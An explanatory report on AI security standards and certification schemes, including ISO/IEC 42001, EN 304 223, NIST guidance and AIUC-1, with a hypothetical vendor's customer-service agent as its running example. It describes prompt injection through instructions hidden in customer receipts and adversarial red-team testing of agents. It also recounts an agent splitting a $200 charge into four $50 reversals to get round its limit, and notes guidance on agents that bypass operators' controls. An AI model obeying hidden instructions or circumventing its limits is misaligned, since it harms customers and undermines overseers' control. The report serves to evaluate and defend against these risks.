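ISO and IEC publish a standard only after national standards bodies have commented and voted on successive drafts. They began work on ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, in 2022 and published it on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). In a blog post written at the final-draft stage, a practitioner blames ISO's slowness on the effort of getting everyone involved to agree (ISO27001security, *AI security standard 27090*).

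The resulting standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* describes about a page of advice on each, covering the possible consequences and how to detect and reduce the threat. The standard is all guidance, so Pellworth can't get a certificate for following it. According to the same commentary, it concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely leaves out design flaws, accidents and insiders. No attacker was behind the agent that made four $50 reversals to help a customer, so Pellworth probably won't find much in the standard about that problem.

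ETSI's committee was much faster. It published its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025, opened a combined public enquiry and vote on 8 September, and adopted them as a European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies from more than 30 countries took part, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026).

ETSI could move quickly because it started with a nearly finished text. In January 2025, the British government had published a voluntary AI security code with 13 principles, based on the 2023 guidelines. The government had held its own consultation on the code, so most of the arguing had happened before the European vote began. EN 304 223 also has 13 principles, and its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". According to techUK, the British government now plans to update its code to match the European standard, so Pellworth would do better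 to work from the standard.

EN 304 223 is 16 pages long and free to download. It covers an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, and assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. Pellworth is both a developer, because it trained the sorting model, and an operator. It would have to keep an inventory of its AI assets, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, log what the system and its users do, and rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. One example in ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128, is a company's customer-service chatbot.

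About two-thirds of the provisions use "shall", which marks a requirement, and the rest use "should", which marks a recommendation. Some of the provisions that would help the bank most are only recommendations. Pellworth must test the agent before release and keep logs, but it need not hire independent testers or analyse the logs for signs of an attack. Developers are also advised, but not required, to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. A supplier can meet every requirement without taking these optional steps, so the bank would have to ask about them separately. ETSI (2026) plans a report, TR 104 159, on applying the standard to generative AI, which may deal with prompt injection more directly.

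The European Union's AI Act also depends on committees. The Act sets broad legal requirements, and two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical detail. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to one of these "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed on shortcuts, such as publishing a draft without a final vote if it had passed the public enquiry. They hoped to finish by the end of 2026. Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

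The AI cybersecurity standard, provisionally numbered prEN 18282, is part of this delayed work. It has to add detail to Article 15 of the Act, which lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't listed by name, though it could count as an input designed to make a model err. Work on assessment has also run late. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), CEN-CENELEC's review of existing methods, came out a year after the due date on its record.

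ETSI says EN 304 223 supports the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but the standard was developed outside this process. A supplier that advertises compliance with a "European Standard" does not necessarily have the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard brings.

### Voluntary guidance from government

NIST, which has no power to regulate, is the main author of AI security standards in the United States. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of its main text on AI security, numbered IR 8596. The public had 45 days to comment, until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller draft later that year.

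The profile adds AI to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's widely used guide to managing security risks. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes three themes in the draft: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each theme, NIST suggests priorities under the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). These priorities are only considerations, so Pellworth could use the part on securing AI systems to organise its work but not as the basis for an audit.

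NIST guidance can become binding later if a contract requires it. Federal contractors already have to apply SP 800-53, an older NIST catalogue of security controls, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), and CMMC is another example. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* expect that regulators and plaintiffs may use the new profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Law firms earn money from such worries, but there are precedents for NIST guidance becoming binding.

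NIST also issued ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents in October 2026, together with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They cover AI agents that act without instruction and bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are for developers of the most advanced models, so they apply to Pellworth's supplier more than to Pellworth. NIST also plans to adapt its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, and may add a part on misuse and malfunction, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports. That part could cover the four reversals. An executive order has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, which may affect searches for these texts.

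### Private schemes and faster revision

The committees and NIST had produced only one text that Pellworth could try to get an audit against.

| Text | Latest step | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| British AI security code | Published January 2025, update planned to match EN 304 223 | Use EN 304 223 instead |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025, with conflicting national standards due for withdrawal by 30 September 2026 | Contains requirements, but the test method was unfinished in January 2026 |
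| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Guidance only |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft December 2025, fuller draft planned for 2026 | Voluntary considerations only |
| European AI cybersecurity standard (prEN 18282) | In preparation, with a target of late 2026 for the delayed drafts | None until publication |

The withdrawal date for EN 304 223 comes from the record in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

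Private scheme owners can update their standards much faster than ISO and IEC because they don't need anyone else's vote. AIUC-1's owner updates it every quarter, and on that schedule an owner could add a new attack within months of its discovery. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to write, enough time for about 16 quarterly updates.

Frequent revision has drawbacks. Two suppliers with the same certificate may have passed different versions of the standard, so a buyer has to check which version each one passed. Outsiders have less time to object to a bad requirement, and the standard's owner decides which objections count. Auditors also need time to learn each change, and for CMMC the new training alone could take up to a year to prepare. A scheme that is revised every quarter can only keep its auditors up to date if the changes are small or it has few auditors.

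It may be better to revise a standard's requirements and its tests at different speeds. A requirement that an agent should not obey instructions hidden in customers' documents could stand for ten years. The hostile documents used to test it should change every few months, and the scheme should keep some of them secret, or vendors will tune their agents to the published ones. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on data withheld from their developers. This could let a slow public body run tests that stay fresh.

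### Eighteen initiatives, and what they have in common

Pellworth also has to work out which of these efforts matter. The security company Zenity (2026) mapped 18 AI security initiatives, at least six of which started between April and August 2026. Zenity puts only six of the 18 in its category of standards and best practices. The others include Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, and groups that share information about threats.

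The overlap on AI agents is a bigger problem. Seven of the 18 initiatives work on securing agents. Zenity lists five industry groups (CoSAI, OWASP, MLCommons, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance), NIST's Agent Standards Initiative and China's state standards programme. It found no shared working group connecting the six other than China's, although some of the same companies support several of them. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives. If each group chooses its own way to identify agents and authorise their actions, Pellworth may have to build the same safeguard several times.

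Only two or three initiatives work on certification. Joining an alliance usually means paying a fee or contributing staff, with no audit, so the bank should not treat a membership logo as evidence of security. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, sponsors CoSAI and has a seat on its governing board, so it has a stake in how the groups divide the work. However, it recommends only a shared registry or a standing liaison and sees no need for a merger.

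Buyers are also confused by the number of alliances and standards. Willing (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers*, describes companies that already run too many security products and now have to work out which alliances are relevant to them. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and add that firms don't know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check them.

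### One scheme or several

Too many schemes can stop a sound vendor from getting certified at all. In the earlier example, a certificate brought Pellworth $50,000 a year in extra profit and cost it $30,000. Suppose buyers divide evenly among three schemes, and each buyer accepts only its own scheme's certificate. Each certificate then brings in only about $16,700, so Pellworth does best to apply for none. All three together would bring in $50,000 but cost $70,000, even if Pellworth could reuse its evidence and pay only the $20,000 fee for each of the second and third audits.

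If buyers accept any of the three certificates, Pellworth needs only one. But a vendor with poor security will then choose the most lenient scheme, and a bank that can't tell the schemes apart has to trust all three less. Several schemes also compete for the few auditors who understand AI, and CMMC showed how badly a shortage of assessors can delay a programme.

The argument for competition is that nobody yet knows which tests predict whether an agent will cause harm. Rival schemes can try different tests, and a mistake in one affects only its own clients. Settling on one scheme early could leave everyone using a poor method for a long time. SOC 2 auditors still use criteria from 2017, and merging several national schemes into the Common Criteria didn't stop evaluations from outlasting the products they covered. The owner of the only accepted scheme would also have less reason to improve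 it.

The card networks started with separate security programmes, then used their control of card payments to enforce a single standard. No buyer or group of buyers has that much power over AI suppliers.

Competition helps only if buyers can see which scheme works better, and the evidence from TRUSTe and Gujarat suggests that they usually can't. The best immediate step would be to agree on a list of threats and on how to report test results, and to let the tests compete for a while. If every scheme had to report how many and what kinds of hostile receipts it sent, and how many the agent obeyed, the bank could compare two suppliers with different certificates. Faveri and colleagues propose a similar order for standards bodies, with common infrastructure first, then faster standards, then certification as the unifying layer.

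### What mapping tables can and cannot do

Scheme owners and standards bodies often respond to fragmentation with mapping tables, which match the provisions of one text with related provisions in another. ETSI has mapped EN 304 223 to the AI Act, NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines. Here is a short illustration for Pellworth, if it already had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate:

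| Provision in EN 304 223 | Related control in ISO/IEC 27001 | What Pellworth would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor AI security training to staff roles | Security awareness, education and training | That the training covers attacks on AI, such as poisoned support messages |
| Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Access rights | That somebody assessed the agent's permissions as well as those of the staff |
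| Test systems before release as part of a security assessment | Security testing in development and acceptance | Tests of the agent's behaviour as well as its program code |
| Rerun evaluations on released models before using them | Supplier security, in part | Its own results for the rented model |

Using the table, Pellworth can reuse its training records and access lists and spend its time on the last column. A standards body can use the same technique to find what it hasn't covered yet. ETSI (2025) did this by comparing the AI Act with its own work programme, in a report titled as a mapping and gap analysis.

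But a match between two provisions only means that they cover the same subject. One may be much stricter. In the row on testing, for example, an ordinary code check could satisfy the ISO/IEC 27001 control without anyone sending the agent a hostile receipt. The mapping also compares only the wording of the provisions, not what an audit covered. Pellworth's certificate might cover its office network but not the agent, in which case the auditor never looked at the agent's permissions, however well the provisions match.

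Mappings also go out of date. The NIST profile that ETSI mapped existed only as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST planned to revise it. If a scheme changes every quarter, any mapping to it needs checking just as often. Buyers should also look at who made the mapping, since a company selling a certificate benefits from showing that the certificate covers as many other standards as possible.

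The bank can therefore use a mapping to shorten its questionnaire, but not as a second certificate. For one certificate to replace another, the owner of the second scheme would have to accept the first scheme's audit results, and would need to know how its auditors had tested. Accreditation bodies already recognise one another's work in this way, but AI security schemes would need a common test method before they could accept one another's prompt injection results.

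## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

The public standards still lack an agreed test for prompt injection, but Pellworth can already get a certificate for the way it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply for certification, whatever its size. The auditor checks whether the organisation has a working method for deciding what its AI may do, who is responsible for it and what happens when it goes wrong. The audit does not cover how the AI behaves, so the bank needs to assess that separately.

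### What the clauses require

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) adopts the standard unchanged as an Indian standard. The first three clauses cover scope and definitions, and the requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which fill only 12 pages.

Clause 4 requires Pellworth to define its roles. It produces the sorting model, provides the agent to the bank and is a customer of the developer whose model it rents, and its duties differ in each role. It must identify everyone with a stake in its AI, including the bank, the bank's customers and the regulators, and decide which of their requirements the management system will address. It then writes down the scope, which limits what the auditor examines. Pellworth must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and one sentence will probably be enough for this.

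Clause 5 makes the directors responsible for the AI management system. They must issue an AI policy, provide the staff and money, and give someone the authority to run the system and report back to them.

Pellworth does most of its thinking under clause 6. It sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then assesses its AI risks by a method consistent enough to compare this year's results with last year's. It also carries out an AI system impact assessment, which looks at the consequences for individuals and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. These consequences can differ a lot from the risks to Pellworth. If the agent wrongly closes a $50 dispute, Pellworth loses almost nothing, but the customer may miss a bill payment. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026) of the certification body Schellman expect companies to do the impact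 assessment first, because it shows which risks to evaluate.

Pellworth next chooses controls to treat the risks and checks them against the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A to see whether it has missed any. It then gives its reason for including or leaving out each control in a statement of applicability. Management has to approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

Clause 7 covers support, such as competent staff, evidence of their training, and documents under version control. Under clause 8, Pellworth carries out its plans. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes, and it has to control relevant products and services from outside suppliers, including the rented model. A major update by the developer would normally require a new assessment. Unless Pellworth's own procedures require more, that assessment doesn't have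 to include any testing, and two managers can meet, read the developer's release notes and record that the risk hasn't changed.

Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a regular review by top management, and clause 10 sets out how to deal with failures. If Pellworth found in its logs that the agent had made four $50 reversals to cover a $200 charge, it would have to deal with the loss, find the cause, look for other limits that the agent could get round in small steps, and later check that the fix worked. ISO/IEC 27090, the new guidance on AI security threats, largely leaves out accidents like this one, so ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful to Pellworth here.

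### The 38 controls

Annex A sorts its controls into nine groups.

| Group | Controls | What they cover | Example at Pellworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with other policies, regular reviews | Which decisions the agent may take alone |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way to report concerns | A support worker reports a bad reversal |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and people behind each system | A list that shows the agent's dependence on the rented model |
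| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals and society | What a wrongly closed dispute costs a customer |
| Life cycle | 9 | Objectives, design, testing, release, monitoring, technical documents, logs | Conditions for releasing a new version |
| Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data | Where the old support conversations came from |
| Information for others | 4 | User information, reports of harm, notice of incidents | A plan for telling the bank about an incident |
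| Use | 3 | Responsible use, in line with the system's purpose | A check that nobody uses the agent to approve loans |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities | Who tests the agent after the developer's updates |

An organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls and can add its own. Manimbo and Sigman say that most of them should apply to any organisation, which usually needs to work out how much of each one a supplier is responsible for. For example, Pellworth can document the origin of the data behind its sorting model, but not the data behind the model it rents.

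The standard also has 25 pages of advice on putting the controls into practice. Companies must consider this advice but don't have to justify departing from it.

### What the auditor doesn't test

The control on testing requires Pellworth to document how it verifies the system and to specify criteria, but Pellworth chooses the tests and the pass mark. Pellworth might decide that the agent is ready for release when it answers 95% of routine questions correctly, and never test it with a hostile receipt. A good auditor would ask why the risk assessment ignored such a well-known attack. But if Pellworth considered the attack, judged the risk acceptable because each reversal is limited to $50, and had a director approve that judgement, it may well meet the standard.

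Two certified suppliers can therefore present very different risks. One supplier's agent might obey one hostile receipt in 100 and the other's one in three, and the bank could not tell from the certificates which was which. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not certify products or services".

Some certificate holders blur this in their advertising. TigerEye (2025), which sells AI software for analysing business data, announced its certificate with a statement from its co-founder that customers "can rely on every answer being accurate". The software shows the source data behind each answer, which helps customers to check it, but the certificate is no evidence that the answers are right.

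Security also gets limited attention. The standard's advice on controls includes identifying threats specific to AI, with three examples: data poisoning, model stealing, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. The list is open-ended but omits prompt injection, which was named more than a year before the standard came out.

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 points organisations to ISO/IEC 27001 for ordinary security. Suppose Pellworth leaves its sorting model's weights on a server that any employee can reach. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor routinely checks access rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might notice the problem while following up the risk of model stealing, but has no list of ordinary security controls to check. The two standards share the same clause structure, so a company can run one internal audit programme and one management review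 for both. Manimbo and Sigman suggest, for instance, that one risk committee meeting can cover security, privacy and AI.

### From stage 1 to the certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors judge whether Pellworth is ready for stage 2. They review the scope, the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, and check whether Pellworth has started its internal audits and management reviews. They might find that the scope names the agent but leaves out the sorting model. Pellworth can correct this before stage 2, which the auditors plan using their stage 1 findings.

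In stage 2, the auditors check whether Pellworth does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and follow records from start to finish. They might ask a support worker how to report a concern about the agent, or pick some changes to the sorting model and look for the approvals. They look at only a sample. If Pellworth made 120 changes in a year and skipped the approval for six of them, auditors who pick ten at random have a 59% chance of missing all six.

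A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. Suppose the developer made a major update to the rented model in March and Pellworth never reassessed the risk. If Pellworth handled its other changes properly, the failure is probably a minor nonconformity. If Pellworth has no working process for reassessing risks, the failure is a major one, because the management system can't then work as intended. Either way, Pellworth must make a correction, which is to assess the March update now, and take corrective action to remove the cause, for instance by having every notice from the developer open a task for a named engineer.

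The certification body must verify the fix for each major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan for fixing a minor one. If it can't verify the fixes for major nonconformities within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and another follows in the next calendar year. These audits cover only part of the management system, but they always include internal audits, management reviews, complaints and progress on earlier nonconformities. Patil, who manages compliance at Amazon's cloud business AWS, reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS announced its certificate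 in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. This means that the auditors recorded no problems in what they sampled, but not that they looked for faults in the AI services themselves.

If the developer of Pellworth's rented model updates it every month, the model will change about 12 times between visits. During that time, the bank depends on Pellworth to follow its own procedures.

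### Rules for the auditors

An auditor who knows little about AI can confirm that a risk assessment exists but can't tell whether it is any good. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is meant to deal with this. For bodies that certify AI management systems, it adds requirements to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. It has sections on technical competence, how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and the use of outside experts (ISO, 2025). ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles data quality, ethics and transparency in AI.

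The new standard also has a binding annex on audit time, followed by nine pages of worked examples. Auditors who compete on price can easily cut time, as the cheap audits in Gujarat showed. Suppose one certification body offers Pellworth an eight-day audit at £1,200 a day, and another offers three days at the same rate. The second would save Pellworth £6,000. If nobody enforced a minimum, both would lead to the same certificate. An accreditation body can now compare the days on the invoice with the number the annex requires.

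Certificates issued before July 2025 deserve closer checking because the certification bodies worked without ISO/IEC 42006. The audits may still have been good, and a buyer can ask whether the certification body has since applied the standard in a surveillance audit.

Buyers should also check whether the certification body was accredited, and for which standard. The American accreditation body ANAB opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024. ANSI reported that 15 certification bodies had applied at a time when the first few were still nearing approval. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September that it was the first to gain accreditation, nine months after the standard came out.

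The United Kingdom took more than a year longer. UKAS ran a pilot and watched audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. It listed seven certification bodies as close to the end of the process and 12 more behind them. BSI finished first and announced its accreditation on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025), so a BSI certificate from that December may well be accredited. Sources usually date the accreditation to January 2026. CEPA gives that date, and it matches the news report in BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026).

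Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported a second British accreditation in March, and BSI added American accreditation the same month (BSI, 2026). The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, has accredited both BSI and DNV, another large certification body.

The earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates were almost certainly unaccredited when issued, because accreditation bodies usually watch a certification body audit real clients before approving it. A-LIGN, an American audit firm, issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the AI video company Synthesia before A-LIGN was accredited. When ANAB accredited A-LIGN, the firm announced that Synthesia and its other customers would now have accredited certification. The original audit had already taken place, so a bank that relies on an early certificate should ask what the certification body reviewed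 or repeated before making the certificate accredited.

Other certification bodies may never apply for accreditation. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), which carries BSI's own press release, says the rush to sell AI audits has raised questions of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI gains customers from this worry, but it is reasonable, because nobody independent checks how strict an unaccredited provider is. Even a well-known certification body may not be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, because accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't extend to it. ANAB and UKAS list online which bodies they have accredited for AI management systems.

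### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Reliable counts of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are scarce. According to one company press release, the ISO Survey counted fewer than 300 valid certificates worldwide at the end of 2025. The figure is second-hand, and buyers should treat it as unconfirmed unless ISO's own results support it. If it is right, there was less than one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for every 320 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates the survey counted a year earlier.

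The true number could well be higher. The survey leaves out clients of unaccredited providers, and German certification bodies may not report their AI certificates. A count for the end of 2025 would also miss most certificates from bodies accredited around that time.

The number of certificates for a new standard can rise quickly. IAF reports that certificates for ISO 45001, the health and safety standard published in 2018, increased by 392% in 2020. However, many of the newly certified companies were switching from an older British standard, and AI management has no older standard to switch from.

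Surveys of intentions suggest much wider uptake. In BSI's research, 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, a claim that requires no audit. Perforce (2026), a software company that is itself certified, acknowledged in February that only a small percentage of organisations had announced a certificate.

The early holders were mostly companies that sell AI to other businesses. Besides Synthesia and AWS, they included Evisort, which makes AI software for legal professionals and hired Schellman as its auditor, according to Evisort's compliance-software supplier, TrustCloud. Manimbo and Sigman have since seen law firms, medical device companies and advertising agencies apply for certification.

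Buyers should read a certificate's scope first, because it determines which products the certificate covers. AWS's first certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A bank that used another AWS service for AI in late 2024 could not rely on that certificate. Perforce's certificate covers seven named products and features, and the company planned to add more during 2026.

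Scope can also follow legal boundaries. KPMG (2025) announced a certificate for KPMG International, the body that coordinates the accounting network, and said that member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already held their own. A client of the French firm can't assume that any of these five certificates covers the staff working for it.

News reports can overstate what a certificate covers. Emirates 24/7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* says that the Dubai International Financial Centre's certificate covers an "ecosystem" of more than 10,000 registered companies. Auditors are very unlikely to have examined how all of them manage AI, so a bank that deals with one of these companies should ask for that company's own certificate.

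CEPA reports that CEN and CENELEC published the first European standard designed to help companies comply with the AI Act in July 2026. It covers quality controls at providers of high-risk systems, and a company that follows it will gain a presumption of conformity once the Commission formally recognises it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute, but European buyers may confuse the two standards because Europe has also adopted the ISO text, which SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, sells as EN ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

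### Does it reward paperwork?

The text gives critics some support, since 25 of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something. A supplier could buy template policies, hold a few meetings just to produce minutes and set itself easy tests. If the auditor accepted these, the bank would learn very little from the certificate. Ready-made minutes like those alleged in the Delve case would work just as well for the management reviews in clause 9.

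Defenders answer that governance has to come first. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 설명*, from Snowflake, a data company that holds the certificate, argues that many AI governance programmes have policies but weak processes, so controls that looked adequate at launch fail when a model changes or a supplier updates a feature. Snowflake concedes that a certificate doesn't answer every technical question, but says it reduces buyers' doubt about whether formal processes and management oversight exist. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia told CEPA that the standards gave his company structure for managing AI risks, and that rigid laws struggle to keep up with the technology. Both companies have an interest in the certificate's reputation.

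Their argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose Pellworth's agent resists 300 hostile receipts in May, and the developer updates the rented model in June. The May result is useful to the bank only if someone at Pellworth is responsible for noticing the update and repeating the test. But Pellworth could have a policy, a committee and a risk register without ever having sent the agent a hostile receipt. Good management makes it more likely that someone will do the testing, but the certificate doesn't show whether anyone has.

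Neither side offers figures on whether certified companies' AI causes less harm, so the bank has to judge each supplier on the details. The standard helps a little by requiring a company to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The bank can ask for the statement of applicability, the test criteria and the latest results. A supplier that runs its management system properly should be able to produce all three within days, but one that bought its paperwork will probably struggle to produce the results.

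ISO/IEC 42006 also allows a scheme that certifies an AI product to accept the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence about the supplier's management. This avoids duplicate checks and leaves more of the budget for testing the product.

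## Certifying the AI system: AIUC-1, HITRUST and other schemes

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can approve Pellworth's management of AI without testing how its agent handles a hostile receipt. Several newer schemes assess a particular AI system in use, but some are more thorough than others. For AIUC-1, the scheme's owner tests the agent by attacking it. For HITRUST's AI certification, an assessor checks that the company has done its own testing. A listing in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry may be based only on the company's answers to a questionnaire.

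### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response reproduces the AIUC-1 requirements released that month. There are 51 in six domains, not counting two that AIUC has merged into others.

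| Domain | Requirements | What they cover | Example at Pellworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Use, sharing and protection of data | One customer's account details never appear in a reply to another |
| Security | 10 | Resistance to attack, access rights, hosting | The agent ignores instructions hidden in a receipt |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful or out-of-scope answers | The agent declines to give medical advice |
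| Reliability | 4 | Invented answers and unsafe use of tools | The agent can't reverse a charge above its limit |
| Accountability | 15 | Failure plans, approvals, supplier checks, logs | A named person approves a change of model |
| Society | 2 | Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Nobody can use the agent to write malicious software |

Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do. For example, those on code written by an agent would presumably not apply to Pellworth's agent. According to AIUC's filing, at least five requirements are optional for everyone, including a quality management system, flagging high-risk answers for human review, and a way for users to pause or stop the agent.

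Each requirement also includes supplemental controls, which a company can choose to leave out. For example, one requirement covers unsafe tool calls (actions an agent takes through other software). Its core controls restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the rate and value of its transactions, and log what it does. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control.

Pellworth already limited each reversal to $50 when its agent made four of them to cover a $200 charge. Allowing one reversal per customer a day would have prevented this. AIUC-1 calls for limits on rates as well as values but doesn't set their size, so whether an audit caught the problem would depend on whether the auditor thought of this case. A person approving each reversal would probably have noticed, but Pellworth could get certified without human approval of reversals.

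AIUC recommends stronger oversight to regulators than it requires of its own clients. It told the Financial Stability Board that a bank's staff should be able to pause an agent and that someone should test whether this works. The closest requirement in AIUC-1 is optional, although the standard mentions freezing the system as an example of what a failure plan might include.

### How an agent gets the certificate

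Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, a firm that audits agents for AIUC-1, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?*. The company first decides which agent to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, and helps to close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent by giving it hidden instructions, trying to extract data and requesting forbidden actions. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence on the company's controls. Sigman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

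The auditor therefore doesn't attack the agent. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm that audits for the scheme, describes its part as a review of production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* similarly offers an audit of policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC reviews the audit material along with its own test results and issues the certificate.

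AIUC also accredits the auditors. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited Cresta, a customer-service AI company, while AIUC observed. Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November. UKAS also observes certification bodies at work, but unlike AIUC, it doesn't write the standard they audit against or issue the certificates. BSI advertises its three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 on the page where it sells AIUC-1 audits, but those accreditations don't cover AIUC-1.

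Fin, a certified seller of customer-service agents, writes in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and that the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. This is much more frequent than a yearly surveillance audit. But if the developer of Pellworth's rented model updates it every month, four rounds of tests a year will still miss eight of the 12 versions. Pellworth would have to test those itself, because AIUC-1 requires a company to run its own tests before changes that need formal approval, including a change of model.

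Six of the requirements call for outside tests every quarter. The tests cover hostile inputs, harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, invented answers, tool calls, and any other risks the company has listed. The bank could ask Pellworth to list the risk that its system closes a dispute because of instructions in a receipt. Otherwise Pellworth decides what to list, and it may prefer a short list.

### What nearly 3,000 tests can show

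BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced an AIUC-1 certificate in November 2026. The company says the certification involved nearly 3,000 adversarial evaluations, or attempts to make the AI misbehave.

AIUC-1 calls for tests in six areas, so 3,000 attempts spread evenly leave 500 for each. If a weakness lets an attack succeed once in 1,000 attempts on average, 500 attempts have a 61% chance of missing it. If all 3,000 attempts probed that weakness, the chance of missing it would be 5%.

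The number of tests also doesn't show how the agent performed. An agent that resisted every attack could earn the same announcement as one that gave in 300 times before its developers fixed the faults. Early failures needn't count against BlackLine, since finding faults is a reason to test. A buyer would want to know how many attacks succeeded, how serious they were, and whether AIUC retested the agent after the fixes with new attacks or only the old ones, because an agent that has learned to refuse 300 known receipts may still obey a new one.

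Even a very low failure rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers don't pick their attacks at random. An attacker who finds the one receipt in 3,000 that works can send it repeatedly.

Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced its certificate in May. The announcement cited "thousands of adversarial scenarios" but did not give the number of failures, and it said Schellman conducted the certification. Schellman (2026) had explained in February that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the report. A buyer who trusts Schellman's name could easily conclude that Schellman ran the adversarial tests.

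None of the six testing requirements sets a maximum failure rate for certification. They require records of the tests, results and repairs, and the bank needs those records to find out what "passed" meant. AIUC's filing includes a made-up example, close to Pellworth's case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The report in that example gives the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs, the retest and the remaining risk. The bank should ask Pellworth for a similar report and not rely on the certificate alone.

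### Can AIUC be trusted to fail its own customers?

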